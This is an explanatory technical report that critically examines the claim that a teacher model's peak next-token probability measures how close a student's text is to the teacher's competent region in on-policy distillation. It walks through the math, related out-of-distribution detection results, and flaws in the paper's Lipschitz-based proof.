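# A teacher model's maximum next-token probability as a proxy for closeness to its competent region

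## Background: a teacher that grades text it did not write

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to copy the predictions of a larger one, the teacher. In one variant for language models, on-policy distillation, the student writes a text and the teacher scores it piece by piece. Those scores are only as good as the teacher's predictions on that text, and a weaker model's text may be unlike anything the teacher handles well. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating this risk from the highest probability the teacher gives to any next piece of text, which takes almost no computation to obtain.

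### From a prefix to a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it takes the prefix (the prompt and all tokens so far) and computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A logit can be negative or very large, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function makes the conversion: it exponentiates each logit, which makes every value positive, and divides by the total, which makes the values sum to one. For a token i with logit z_i,

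p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software running the model then picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the prefix and repeats the whole step.

Suppose the prefix is "Solve 2x + 6 = 10. First subtract", the vocabulary has only four tokens, and the teacher's logits for them are 4, 2, 1 and 0.

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.11 |
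| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.04 |
| x | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The peak probability, or max-p, is the largest entry in the last column, here 0.83. Entropy, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, uses the whole column and is 0.60 here with natural logarithms. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. With four equally likely tokens, entropy is log 4, about 1.39, and the peak probability is 0.25.

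A high peak usually goes with low entropy, but entropy depends on how the remaining probability is spread and the peak doesn't. Two tokens at 0.5 each give a peak of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. One token at 0.5 with three others sharing the rest equally gives the same peak but an entropy of 1.24.

Both numbers also depend on temperature, a setting that softmax divides the logits by before exponentiating them. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the peak for the same four logits from 0.83 to 0.58 but doesn't change the order of the tokens. Peak probabilities are therefore only comparable at the same temperature, which Liu and colleagues keep at 1 in their main experiments.

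### Why the student came to write the text

Distillation in its present form goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which dealt with image and speech classifiers. They trained a small network (the student) on the full set of probabilities from a large one (the teacher). They called these probabilities soft targets, and used them because the probabilities of the wrong answers also carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but much less likely to be mistaken for a carrot. A student that learns such ratios learns something about how the teacher generalises. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors and a smaller network trained the ordinary way made 146. That number fell to 74 when the smaller network also had to match the teacher's softened predictions.

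The idea applies directly to language models, with each prefix as one example and the teacher's next-token distribution as its soft target. This leaves open where the prefixes should come from, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, treat as a separate choice from the loss. The older practice took prefixes from text that the teacher or a human had written, which is convenient because the text can be produced once and reused.

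When the student writes on its own, every token it produces becomes part of its next prefix, including any mistakes, and its training included no text containing its own mistakes. An early error can then cascade because each later prediction builds on it, as Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues explain in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the older practice of training on teacher-written text to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come from positions a novice rarely reaches.

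Research on imitation learning had already estimated how fast a learner's errors can compound. Song and Zheng recount the result behind DAgger, a 2011 method for training a learner to copy an expert. If the learner errs at a small rate ε in situations the expert would reach, its total extra loss over T steps can grow like εT² in the worst case, because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T of the steps that follow. DAgger lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would do in the situations the learner reaches. This slows the growth, but only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

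On-policy distillation applies the same remedy to language models. The student answers a prompt, the teacher computes its next-token distribution at each prefix of the answer, and training moves the student's distribution towards the teacher's. The student therefore gets some guidance during training on how to continue after its own mistakes.

On-policy distillation spread because of its results. Agarwal and colleagues distilled a model of about 3 billion parameters into students of 77 to 800 million. Averaged over student sizes, the method improved on the starting student 2.1 times as much as the older methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic reasoning. Thinking Machines quote figures from the Qwen3 developers for AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. On-policy distillation took a student to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours,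 while reinforcement learning, which rewards only the outcome of a whole answer, reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. In their own run, Thinking Machines got from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps.

### The reverse-KL loss and the reward for one token

Training usually measures how far apart the two models' distributions are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. The divergence isn't symmetric. Forward KL uses the teacher as P and heavily penalizes the student for giving little probability to anything likely under the teacher. Reverse KL uses the student as P and penalizes it for putting probability where the teacher puts almost none.

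*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argued for using the reverse KL instead. A small model can't represent everything a large one can, so a loss that forces it to cover all of the teacher's options leads it to put probability on text the teacher would hardly ever produce. The reverse KL lets it concentrate on the teacher's main options.

Write π_θ for the student, whose parameters θ change in training, and π_T for the teacher. The reverse-KL loss is

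L(θ) = E [ Σ_t ( log π_θ(x_t | prefix) − log π_T(x_t | prefix) ) ]

where x_t is the token at position t and the average E runs over texts that the student writes. Making this loss small is the same as making the following reward large, token by token:

r_t = log π_T(x_t | prefix) − log π_θ(x_t | prefix)

Suppose the student, given the equation from before, is torn between subtracting 6 and subtracting 10:

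| Next token | Teacher | Student | Reward if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.40 | +0.73 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.45 | −1.39 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.88 |
| x | 0.02 | 0.05 | −1.19 |

It writes "10". The teacher's log-probability for that token is −2.19 and the student's is −0.80, so the reward is −1.39, and the update makes "10" less likely after this prefix. Had it written "6", the reward would have been positive and the update would have reinforced the token. The average of the four rewards, weighted by the student's own probabilities, is −0.48, so the reverse KL at this prefix is 0.48. (Liu and colleagues write the per-token term as a cost to be reduced, so its sign is the other way round.)

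Gu and colleagues credit each token with its own reward and the rewards of all the tokens after it. According to *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), current work mostly drops the later rewards, so the grade for a token depends entirely on the teacher's distribution at that one prefix. A negative reward also doesn't show which token would have been better. Song and Zheng point out that such an update raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives them, so if the student gives the right token almost no probability, its logit barely rises. Some versions of the method avoid this by comparing the two models over the whole vocabulary, or over the few most likely tokens.

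The reward also depends on the prefix. Thinking Machines show a student's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the correct answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it. The teacher could solve the problem by itself, but its reward for the last token measured agreement with the student's earlier text, which was wrong.

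### Prefixes the teacher would not have written

On-policy training fixes the student's mismatch by training it on the kind of prefix it will see in use, but this creates a mismatch for the teacher. The teacher now has to predict the next token after text it would not have written, which may contain odd phrasing, false steps, or a plan it would have dropped earlier. *O$^2$PD* (2026) calls student prefixes "off-policy for the teacher."

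In the standard setup, the teacher's weights are fixed, so the same prefix gives the same distribution throughout training. Only the student's text can make a prefix unfamiliar to the teacher. This can happen within a single answer, as the student's text makes up more of the prefix, or over the course of training, as the student's writing changes.

A model that is good at a task may not be good at taking it over halfway. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) makes this point about teachers that solve problems well from a clean start. Some measurements in *Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) support it. There, a teacher, Qwen3-4B, continued partial answers by its student on five sets of competition mathematics problems. It reached the correct answer 60.99% of the time from the bare problem, 28.91% from the first half of a student's answer, and 22.36% from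 the first nine tenths. A second teacher, with 7 billion parameters, fell much less, from 46.63% to 37.08% at the halfway point.

These falls are large, but it isn't clear how much of them unfamiliarity explains. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same test on the teacher's own half-finished answers, so, as they note, the comparison can't separate the effect of who wrote the prefix from the effects of its length and how hard it is to continue. A student's half-finished answer may also contain an error that would lead any model continuing from it to a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to train the teacher on student prefixes first and then freeze it. Liu and colleagues report a similar fall in both the teacher's accuracy and its confidence, which they call supervision fidelity decay.

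Liu and colleagues explain it in terms of distance, and the claim at issue here, which they published in May 2026, also rests on distance. They assume that the teacher's output changes smoothly with its input, so that a small change to the prefix can only produce a limited change in the next-token distribution. Under that assumption, the drop in peak probability from a familiar prefix to a student's prefix is at most a multiple of the distance between them. They conclude that a higher peak probability implies that the student's prefix is closer to the teacher's competent region, meaning the prefixes from which it gives good guidance.

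That would be very useful if it were right, because directly testing whether a teacher can be trusted at a given prefix takes a lot of compute. The teacher has to finish the answer many times so that we can count how often it is correct. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) did this with 16 continuations from every point where it cut off a student's answer. Doing the same at each position of a single 5,000-token answer would take 80,000 continuations, and it would also require problems with known correct answers.

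Computing the peak probability requires neither continuations nor an answer key. The teacher already processes the student's text to compute the rewards, and Thinking Machines note that this takes a single forward pass (one run of the text through the network). That pass produces the logits at every prefix, and the peak at each prefix is the largest of the resulting probabilities. Liu and colleagues prefer the peak to entropy partly because, they say, it requires only a search for the maximum and not a full softmax. Turning the largest logit into a probability still requires a sum over the whole vocabulary, so the peak saves less computation than this suggests, but the reward calculation needs that sum anyway.

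With such an indicator, one could cut off a student's answer where the teacher's guidance stops being useful, or give less weight to later rewards. Liu and colleagues use it to steer the student towards text on which the teacher does better.

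## What the competent region is and how distance from it could be measured

To check whether a high peak probability means that a prefix is close to the teacher's competent region, one needs to know which prefixes are in the region and how to measure the distance to it. The formula in Liu and colleagues uses

d(x, X_T) = min d(x, x*), taken over all x* in X_T

A prefix x's distance from the competent region is its distance from its anchor prefix, the nearest member of the in-distribution set X_T. The paper defines neither X_T nor the distance d between two prefixes. It also uses "training distribution", "in-distribution manifold" and "competent region" interchangeably, though they could refer to at least three different sets.

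### Three readings of the region

The competent region, X_T, could be the set of prefixes that resemble the teacher's training data, as Liu and colleagues suggest when they write that student text drifts away from the teacher's training distribution. It could also be the set of prefixes that the teacher would write, since their experiment compares student prefixes with the teacher's own. Or it could be the set of prefixes from which the teacher reaches a correct answer, which is closest to the ordinary meaning of "competent" and matters most for distillation. This report calls these three kinds of prefixes familiar, teacher-like and solvable, respectively.

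A few hypothetical prefixes show how these come apart:

| Prefix | Familiar | Teacher-like | Solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common type of problem that the teacher always gets wrong, with the teacher's usual first line | yes | yes | no |
| An oddly worded but sound derivation: "2x and 6 make 10, throw the 6 out of both, 2x is left as 4" | no | no | yes |
| A correct solution in the style of a web forum, full of typing errors | yes | no | yes |
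| The teacher's own text after it has got stuck repeating one sentence | no | yes | no |

An example for the first row is counting the ways to seat five people at a round table. There are 24, because turning the table doesn't give a new seating. A teacher could have seen thousands of such problems and still answer 120 every time. Its guidance would be bad even though the text is familiar.

With real data too, a classifier can stay accurate on text that is easy to tell apart from its training data. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews, then tested it on business reviews. A language model trained on the film reviews could tell the two kinds of review apart almost perfectly, yet the classifier was 94.4% accurate on the business reviews and 93.8% accurate on the film reviews.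 Another classifier, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 90.1% to 67.5% accuracy on a new dataset, although that dataset was slightly harder to recognise as unfamiliar than the business reviews were.

Each reading also needs a cutoff. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so the teacher could in principle write any prefix. If X_T contained everything the teacher could write, every distance would be zero. If X_T contained only exact training texts, almost no new prefix would be in it, and many models' training data isn't public. The solvable set needs a minimum success rate, and checking whether a prefix meets it requires completing the prefix many times, which using peak probability is supposed to avoid.

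### Candidates for the distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one prefix into another. It can be computed exactly without a model, but it only measures differences in wording. Changing "subtract 6" to "subtract 10" is a single edit (if each number is one token), yet it makes the solution wrong. The odd derivation in the table is many edits from a textbook version but just as sound. Edit distance also tends to grow with length, so a new 5,000-token answer is probably thousands of edits from any existing text, whether or not it is correct.

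A distance between hidden states could get around the wording problem. Before computing logits, the teacher's layers turn each token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which also depends on the earlier tokens. Two prefixes with the same meaning can have similar hidden states even if they share few words. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, average the final-layer hidden states over a text to get one vector h. They do this for many training texts and fit a Gaussian distribution to the results, with mean μ and covariance matrix S. The Mahalanobis distance of a new text is then

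MD(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ)

The matrix S⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much the training texts vary along it. Suppose there are two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances 4 and 0.25. A text 2 units from the mean along the first coordinate has a distance of 2²/4 = 1. A text 2 units from the mean along the second, where training texts hardly vary, has a distance of 2²/0.25 = 16.

This distance is measured to the centre of a set of texts, not to the nearest member as in Liu and colleagues' formula. The difference matters when the texts form several clusters. *Rainproof* (2022) plots the hidden features of text-generation models and finds that they form more than one cluster, so a single mean describes them badly. If a teacher's mathematics and its program code formed two clusters, the mean could fall in the empty space between them, and a nonsensical prefix there would count as very familiar.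 Averaging over tokens is another weakness, because one false step in a long derivation may barely change the average.

Fitting the Gaussian also requires choosing a set of texts. This was easy for Ren and colleagues because they had trained each model for one narrow task, but a general-purpose teacher has no single domain to draw the texts from. The Gaussian could be fitted to a sample of the teacher's own answers, but the distance would then measure how much a prefix resembles those answers, not how familiar it is to the teacher.

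The teacher's log-probability of the whole prefix is a more direct measure of whether a prefix is teacher-like:

log π_T(x) = Σ_s log π_T(x_s | all earlier tokens)

Summing the token log-probabilities takes almost no extra computation, since the rewards already use every term. However, the sum falls with every token, so long texts get low probabilities whatever they contain. Arora and colleagues found whole-text probability highly sensitive to length and used perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. Low perplexity means that the model gave the tokens high probabilities on average. But averaging hides single mistakes here too. In the equation example from the background section, writing "10" (probability 0.11) instead of "6" (0.83) lowers the average log-probability of a 1,000-token answer by only 0.002.

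A low log-probability can also be harmless, since each continuation is unlikely when a sentence could continue in fifty good ways. Log-probability gives one number per prefix, not a distance between two prefixes. Two unrelated texts can have the same number, so it can't be used to identify an anchor prefix.

The log-probability of a prefix is easy to confuse with peak probability. It measures how likely the tokens already written are under the teacher, while peak probability is the highest probability the teacher assigns to any next token. If a student wrote a bizarre paragraph ending in "2 + 2 =", the prefix would have a low log-probability, but the teacher's peak would probably still be close to 1.

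Liu and colleagues come close to a fourth option elsewhere in their analysis, where they measure drift by comparing the teacher's next-token distributions after two prefixes. Suppose d is the largest difference in any token's probability between the two distributions. The smoothness assumption would then hold for every teacher with β = 1, but only because d is defined by the same output differences it is supposed to limit. Two unrelated prefixes would be at distance zero if the teacher happened to assign the same next-token probabilities after both.

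### Likelihood against hidden-state distance

Ren and colleagues compared perplexity with hidden-state distance on summarisation and translation. They trained a summarisation model on BBC news articles and tested whether each score could separate BBC articles from other text. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. These are the results for scores computed from the model's summaries:

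| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| News from 38 publications | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Stories from Reddit | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Forum discussions | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The relative version subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian fitted to general web text, so it shows whether a text is closer to BBC news than to web text in general.

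On CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity did worse than guessing, because the model's summaries of unfamiliar articles tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of familiar ones. A common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", which is fluent but useless. In translation, perplexity scored between 0.34 and 0.66 on nine test sets. The relative distance of the input scored between 0.80 and 0.97 on eight of them and 0.39 on the ninth, legal text, which shared more of its vocabulary with the training data than any other set. The model translated legal text well, so the failure to flag it was harmless.

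Hidden-state distance was clearly better at recognising unfamiliar text but much less good at predicting quality, which is what matters for distillation. Ren and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. On BBC articles, the correlation with human ratings of the summaries was 0.26 for perplexity and 0.05 for the relative distance of the summary. On chat dialogues, the correlation for perplexity fell to 0.07. When they pooled all the summarisation datasets, distance predicted quality better than perplexity (0.39 against 0.30), presumably because it separated out the kinds of text the model handled badly. In translation, perplexity predicted quality better even on the pooled data, at 0.29 against 0.20 for the input distance.

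In both tasks, combining the two scores worked better on the pooled data than using either alone. Ren and colleagues explain that perplexity mostly reflects ambiguity in the text itself, while distance reflects a lack of similar training data. If that's right, we shouldn't expect any single number from the output distribution to measure distance from the training data well.

This has limited implications for a teacher in distillation, because the models were small and for narrow tasks, and the scores covered whole inputs or outputs, not each prefix of a long derivation. Ren and colleagues also tested perplexity, not the maximum next-token probability.

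Arora and colleagues tested a kind of peak probability, the highest probability their classifier gave to any label, against a language model's perplexity. They didn't test hidden-state distance. When the topic or style changed but the task stayed the same, perplexity was better at spotting the unfamiliar text in eleven of twelve comparisons. For the film and business reviews, perplexity scored 0.99 and peak probability scored 0.58. When the new text belonged to categories the classifier had never seen, peak probability was better, scoring 0.79 against 0.60 on news and 0.89 against 0.75 on encyclopedia entries.

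They explain the low scores on changes of style by noting that a well-calibrated classifier is confident whenever it is right. The classifier was mostly right about the business reviews, so its confidence was a poor measure of how familiar they were. This supports using peak probability to judge a teacher's guidance, but it weakens the argument that peak probability works by measuring distance from familiar text.

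Perplexity has its own weakness with repetitive text. Arora and colleagues tested it on examples with the phrase "and true is true" added five times. It scored 0.20, far below guessing, because the repetitive text was more predictable to the language model than normal text. By this measure, a student model stuck in a loop could therefore seem very similar to the teacher.

### Student relevance against teacher reliability

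Several distillation methods limit how much the teacher works from text written only by the student. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) mentions two earlier ones. DistiLLM (2024) refined the loss and the reuse of stored text, and speculative knowledge distillation mixes teacher and student tokens within one answer, which should keep the prefix closer to what the teacher would write.

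Liao and colleagues, who published in July 2026, state the trade-off explicitly. They study agents, meaning models that work over several turns with tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. The prefix at each turn is the history of actions and tool results so far. Ideally, the student would train on the histories it will meet in use, with a perfect target at each one. In practice it trains on histories from some distribution Q, with the teacher's predictions as the target. Write P_S for the distribution of histories that the student produces. At each turn, the gap between the ideal loss and the actual loss is at most

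2B · TV(P_S, Q) + E_Q[ε]

Here B is the largest value that the ideal loss can take, and TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions agree and 1 when they don't overlap. The error ε is how much the loss at a given history changes when the teacher's target is used instead of the perfect one. In the proof, averaging the ideal loss over Q instead of the student's histories changes the average by at most the first term. Replacing the perfect target with the teacher's then changes it by at most the second.

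Ordinary on-policy distillation sets Q = P_S, which makes the first term zero but does nothing to reduce the second. Using only the teacher's histories should keep the second term small but makes the first larger. Nobody can observe ε directly, so Liao and colleagues replace it with a measure of how far Q is from P_T, the distribution of the teacher's own histories. They assume that the histories where the teacher gives good guidance are the ones that resemble its own. The Q that best balances the two terms is then proportional to P_S^γ · P_T^(1−γ), where γ runs from 0 (teacher histories only) to 1 (student histories only).

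Liao and colleagues replay stored teacher histories up to some turn, let the student take that turn, and have the teacher score it. They sample each turn 0.6 times as often as the one before, so they pick the fifth turn about 13% as often as the first. They call this schedule "reliability-aware", but every replayed history is the teacher's own, so the schedule mainly corrects for the student being unlikely to reach the later histories. They concede that the number of turns is a coarse proxy for distance.

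In mathematics with a Python tool, replay gave the student a higher average score than ordinary on-policy distillation in all four teacher–student pairs, by 0.3 to 2.7 points. On search tasks the two methods tied. Replay is still useful there because it generated training text at least four times faster overall, since the student never has to call a tool.

Liao and colleagues say that the gains are largest where the gap between teacher and student is wide. Their scores don't fit this well if the gap means the teacher's lead in accuracy. For the 4-billion-parameter student, which started at 45.0, the gain was 2.7 points with a teacher that scored 49.9, 2.1 with one that scored 55.5, and 1.4 with one that scored 62.7.

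Liao and colleagues also kept the same teacher and took the histories from other models. The student did best with the teacher's own histories and worse with those of larger or stronger models, even though stronger models presumably make fewer mistakes. The experiment measures only the student's final performance, although they call it a direct test of teacher reliability. A stronger model's histories may be less like the student's, which would increase the first term of the bound as well. Still, the result is evidence against treating any correct, well-written text as part of the competent region.

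### Same and different base models

Liu and colleagues looked at how teacher-like student text is for two kinds of teacher-student pairs. In same-base pairs, the teacher is the student's own base model after further reinforcement learning. In different-base pairs, the two models start from different base models. For each token the student wrote, they plotted the student's log-probability against the teacher's at training steps 0, 40 and 80.

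Liu and colleagues describe the points for the same-base pair as staying close to a line at all three steps. The points for the different-base pair scatter much more widely, and the student often generates tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. They regard this gap as the main cause of supervision fidelity decay and the reason the decay shows up clearly in different-base pairs. They give no correlation coefficients, so it's hard to say how large the difference is.

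The paper's main experiments belong to the different-base group, but the models are still related. The smaller student is the 1.5-billion-parameter member of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen series, and its mathematics teacher was made by further training the 7-billion-parameter member. Teacher-student pairs from unrelated developers might scatter more.

The plots are evidence only about teacher-like text. Two models with the same base may well share mistakes. If both give 120 as the number of ways to seat five people at a round table, both will assign the student's wrong answer a high log-probability, and its point will fall on the line.

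A close match doesn't guarantee useful training either. When Liu and colleagues distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-1.7B, the student improved at first and then got steadily worse. They attribute the decline to the student having already converged on the teacher's distribution, which left only small differences to learn from.

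## The bound that links peak probability to distance

Liu and colleagues connect peak probability to distance in a short result they call Proposition 4. Its proof works for any in-distribution set X_T and any distance d, so one can check the logic before deciding which reading of the competent region is right. Write P* for the teacher's next-token distribution after an in-distribution prefix and P_x for its distribution after the student's prefix x. The proposition is

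max P* − max P_x ≤ ‖P* − P_x‖∞ ≤ β · d(x, X_T)

The first term is the drop in peak probability between the two prefixes. The middle term is the largest absolute difference in any single token's probability. The last term is the distance from x to the in-distribution set, multiplied by the constant β.

### Why both steps hold

The first step is true of any two probability distributions over the same tokens. Take the equation example again, with invented numbers for a student's prefix that contains a mistake:

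| Next token | After the anchor prefix | After the student's prefix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| x | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The peak drops from 0.83 to 0.50, a fall of 0.33, and the largest difference in the last column is 0.53. The fall in the peak can never exceed the largest difference. The most likely token after the anchor prefix was "6", and its probability falls by 0.53, to 0.30. The peak after the student's prefix is the largest probability there, so it must be at least 0.30. The peak therefore falls by no more than the probability of "6" does, and that fall can't be more than the largest difference in the column.

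The second step uses the smoothness assumption. For any two prefixes x and y,

‖P_x − P_y‖∞ ≤ β · d(x, y)

This is a Lipschitz condition. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) loosely describes a Lipschitz constant as a bound on a function's slope, so if the input changes by ε, the output changes by at most the constant times ε. Liu and colleagues call a teacher that satisfies this condition β-smooth, although in optimisation that term usually means that a function's gradient is Lipschitz. Let y be the anchor prefix, the member of X_T nearest to x. Its distance from x is d(x, X_T) by definition, and the second step follows.

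The proof needs y to be the nearest prefix in X_T, but the proposition only requires P* to come from "an in-distribution prefix". The bound can fail if P* comes from any other member of X_T. Suppose X_T contains one prefix with a peak of 0.99 and another with a peak of 0.40, and the student writes the second. Its distance from X_T is zero, so if P* came from the first prefix, the proposition would imply that 0.59 ≤ 0. The appendix chooses the nearest prefix, so the mistake is only in the statement of the proposition. It would matter in practice if someone compared a student's prefix with a typical familiar text instead of the nearest one, because the drop in peak probability would then bound only the distance to that text, not the distance to X_T.

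### What a drop in confidence proves

Dividing by β turns the proposition into a statement about distance:

d(x, X_T) ≥ (max P* − max P_x) / β

Suppose the anchor prefix has a peak of 0.95 and β is 0.1, an illustrative value. Then no token's probability can change by more than 0.1 per unit of distance.

| Peak after the student's prefix | Drop from the anchor | Distance from X_T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.35 | at least 3.5 |
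| 0.90 | 0.05 | at least 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0 | at least 0, so no information |

The same reasoning applies to a hillside that is never steeper than 10%. A walker 35 metres below a campsite must be at least 350 metres away from it, but a walker at the same height could be next to it or on the other side of the valley.

A large drop in confidence therefore proves distance from X_T, but high confidence doesn't prove closeness, because Liu and colleagues proved only that prefixes close to X_T have small drops. They read their proposition as the converse, that prefixes with small drops are close to X_T, and write in discussing their experiments that peak probability "directly measures the proximity to the teacher's in-distribution regime".

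The simplest counterexample is a teacher that gives the same distribution, with a peak of 0.95, for every prefix. Because its output is constant, it satisfies the Lipschitz condition for any β, and its peak probability stays at 0.95 however far the prefix is from X_T.

The ranking can also be wrong for less extreme teachers. Suppose prefixes lie along a line, with the only in-distribution prefix at 0, and the vocabulary has two tokens. The peak is 0.95 at 0, falls steadily to 0.60 at a distance of 3.5, and rises at the same rate to 0.95 at a distance of 7. Neither token's probability changes by more than 0.1 per unit of distance, so the condition holds with β = 0.1. Yet the prefix at 7 has a much higher peak than the prefix at 3.5, despite being twice as far away.

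The drop also can't be larger than the anchor's own peak, which limits the distance the bound can prove. In the example above, that limit is 9.5. A prefix 10 or more units away could have any peak without breaking the condition.

Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail, uses the same kind of inequality in its valid direction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) divides the gap between the predicted class's score and another class's score by a Lipschitz constant. The result is a lower bound on how far the input must move before the prediction can change to that other class. With a gap of 0.6 and a constant of 0.1, the input must move at least 6 units. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, includes a general version of this guarantee. A small gap gives only a weak guarantee and doesn't prove that an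 adversarial example is nearby.

The Lipschitz condition is symmetric in the two prefixes, so it limits rises in the peak as much as falls. If β is 0.1 and the anchor prefix has a peak of 0.40, a student prefix with a peak of 0.95 must be at least 5.5 away from the anchor. For a less confident student prefix, with a peak of 0.45, the minimum distance is only 0.5.

The peak also doesn't reflect some changes that the middle term of the proposition would. Suppose the teacher gives "6" a probability of 0.83 and "10" a probability of 0.11 after the anchor prefix, and these probabilities are swapped after the student's prefix. The peak is 0.83 in both cases, so it gives no information about distance. The largest difference for any token is 0.72, so the distance must be at least 7.2.

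The proof also gives no reason to choose the peak over other measures. For example, the second-highest probability satisfies the same inequality, but it would be a strange measure of how familiar a text is.

### Comparing two candidate tokens

Liu and colleagues could reply that their method doesn't need the absolute distance. It uses teacher confidence as a reward, comparing the teacher's peak next-token probabilities one step after each of several tokens the student might write next. The comparison only has to identify which candidate leads to a prefix closer to X_T.

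Write x₁ and x₂ for the prefix after each of two candidates, and m₁ and m₂ for the teacher's peaks there. The appendix moves from the proposition to

m₁ − m₂ ≈ β · [d(x₁, X_T) − d(x₂, X_T)]

The formula has the wrong sign. With peaks of 0.90 and 0.60 and β = 0.1, the left side is 0.30, so the formula puts the candidate with the higher peak about 3 units farther from X_T. But the conclusion in the next sentence of the appendix is that this candidate has caused less drift. The two distances were presumably meant to be in the opposite order.

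The step is still invalid after the sign is corrected, because the proposition gives a separate inequality for each candidate, and one inequality can't be subtracted from another. Suppose both anchors have a peak of 0.95. The first candidate has a peak of 0.90 at a distance of 8, and the second has a peak of 0.60 at a distance of 3.5. The proposition holds for both, since 0.05 ≤ 0.1 × 8 and 0.35 ≤ 0.1 × 3.5. But the corrected formula would equate the difference in peaks, 0.30, with 0.1 × (3.5 − 8), which is −0.45, so it gets the order of the candidates wrong.

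The "≈" holds in general only if the anchors have about the same peak probability and each candidate's peak falls by about β per unit of distance. The Lipschitz condition allows the peak to fall that fast but doesn't require it to fall at all.

There is a valid comparison, which comes from applying the condition directly to the two candidates:

|m₁ − m₂| ≤ β · d(x₁, x₂), and so d(x₁, x₂) ≥ |m₁ − m₂| / β

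Peaks of 0.90 and 0.60 show that the two prefixes are at least 3 units from each other. They don't show which one is closer to X_T, just as knowing that two houses are at least 3 kilometres apart doesn't tell you which is closer to the station. (The candidates differ in a single token, so under edit distance they are 1 unit apart, and β would have to be at least 0.30 to allow this difference in peaks.)

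Liu and colleagues say that a higher peak means only less additional drift, not a return to familiar text. This is weaker than claiming that the prefix is close to X_T, but it still implies that one prefix is closer than another, which the proposition doesn't support.

### The anchor problem

The examples so far have given the anchor's peak. In practice it is unknown, because finding the anchor prefix would require defining X_T and searching through it. The teacher's forward pass gives only the peak after the student's prefix, and ranking prefixes by that peak can give quite a different order from ranking them by the drop. If the peak is 0.90 and the anchor's peak is 0.99, the drop is 0.09, so the distance must be at least 0.9 when β is 0.1. A prefix with a much lower peak of 0.40 could be in X_T itself if the anchor's peak is also 0.40, because there is then no drop.

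This matters because the peak varies widely within familiar text. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy at over a million positions in Qwen3-8B's own answers to competition mathematics problems. It was below 0.01 at 50.64% of positions and above 0.672 at 20% of them. Entropy is never less than −log of the peak, so an entropy below 0.01 means a peak above 0.99. A 60/40 split between two tokens gives an entropy of about 0.672.

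Qwen3-8B wrote all of this text, so if X_T is the set of teacher-like prefixes, every position is at a distance of zero, and distance can't explain the variation in peaks. The variation comes mostly from the kind of token that is due next. Wang and colleagues found the lowest entropy at word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas, where there is usually one way to continue. They found the highest entropy at words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which often begin a new step in the reasoning.

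Related models tend to have high entropy at the same positions. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B further with reinforcement learning, generated answers with the resulting model, and ran the original model over those answers. The two models shared 86.67% of their highest-entropy positions.

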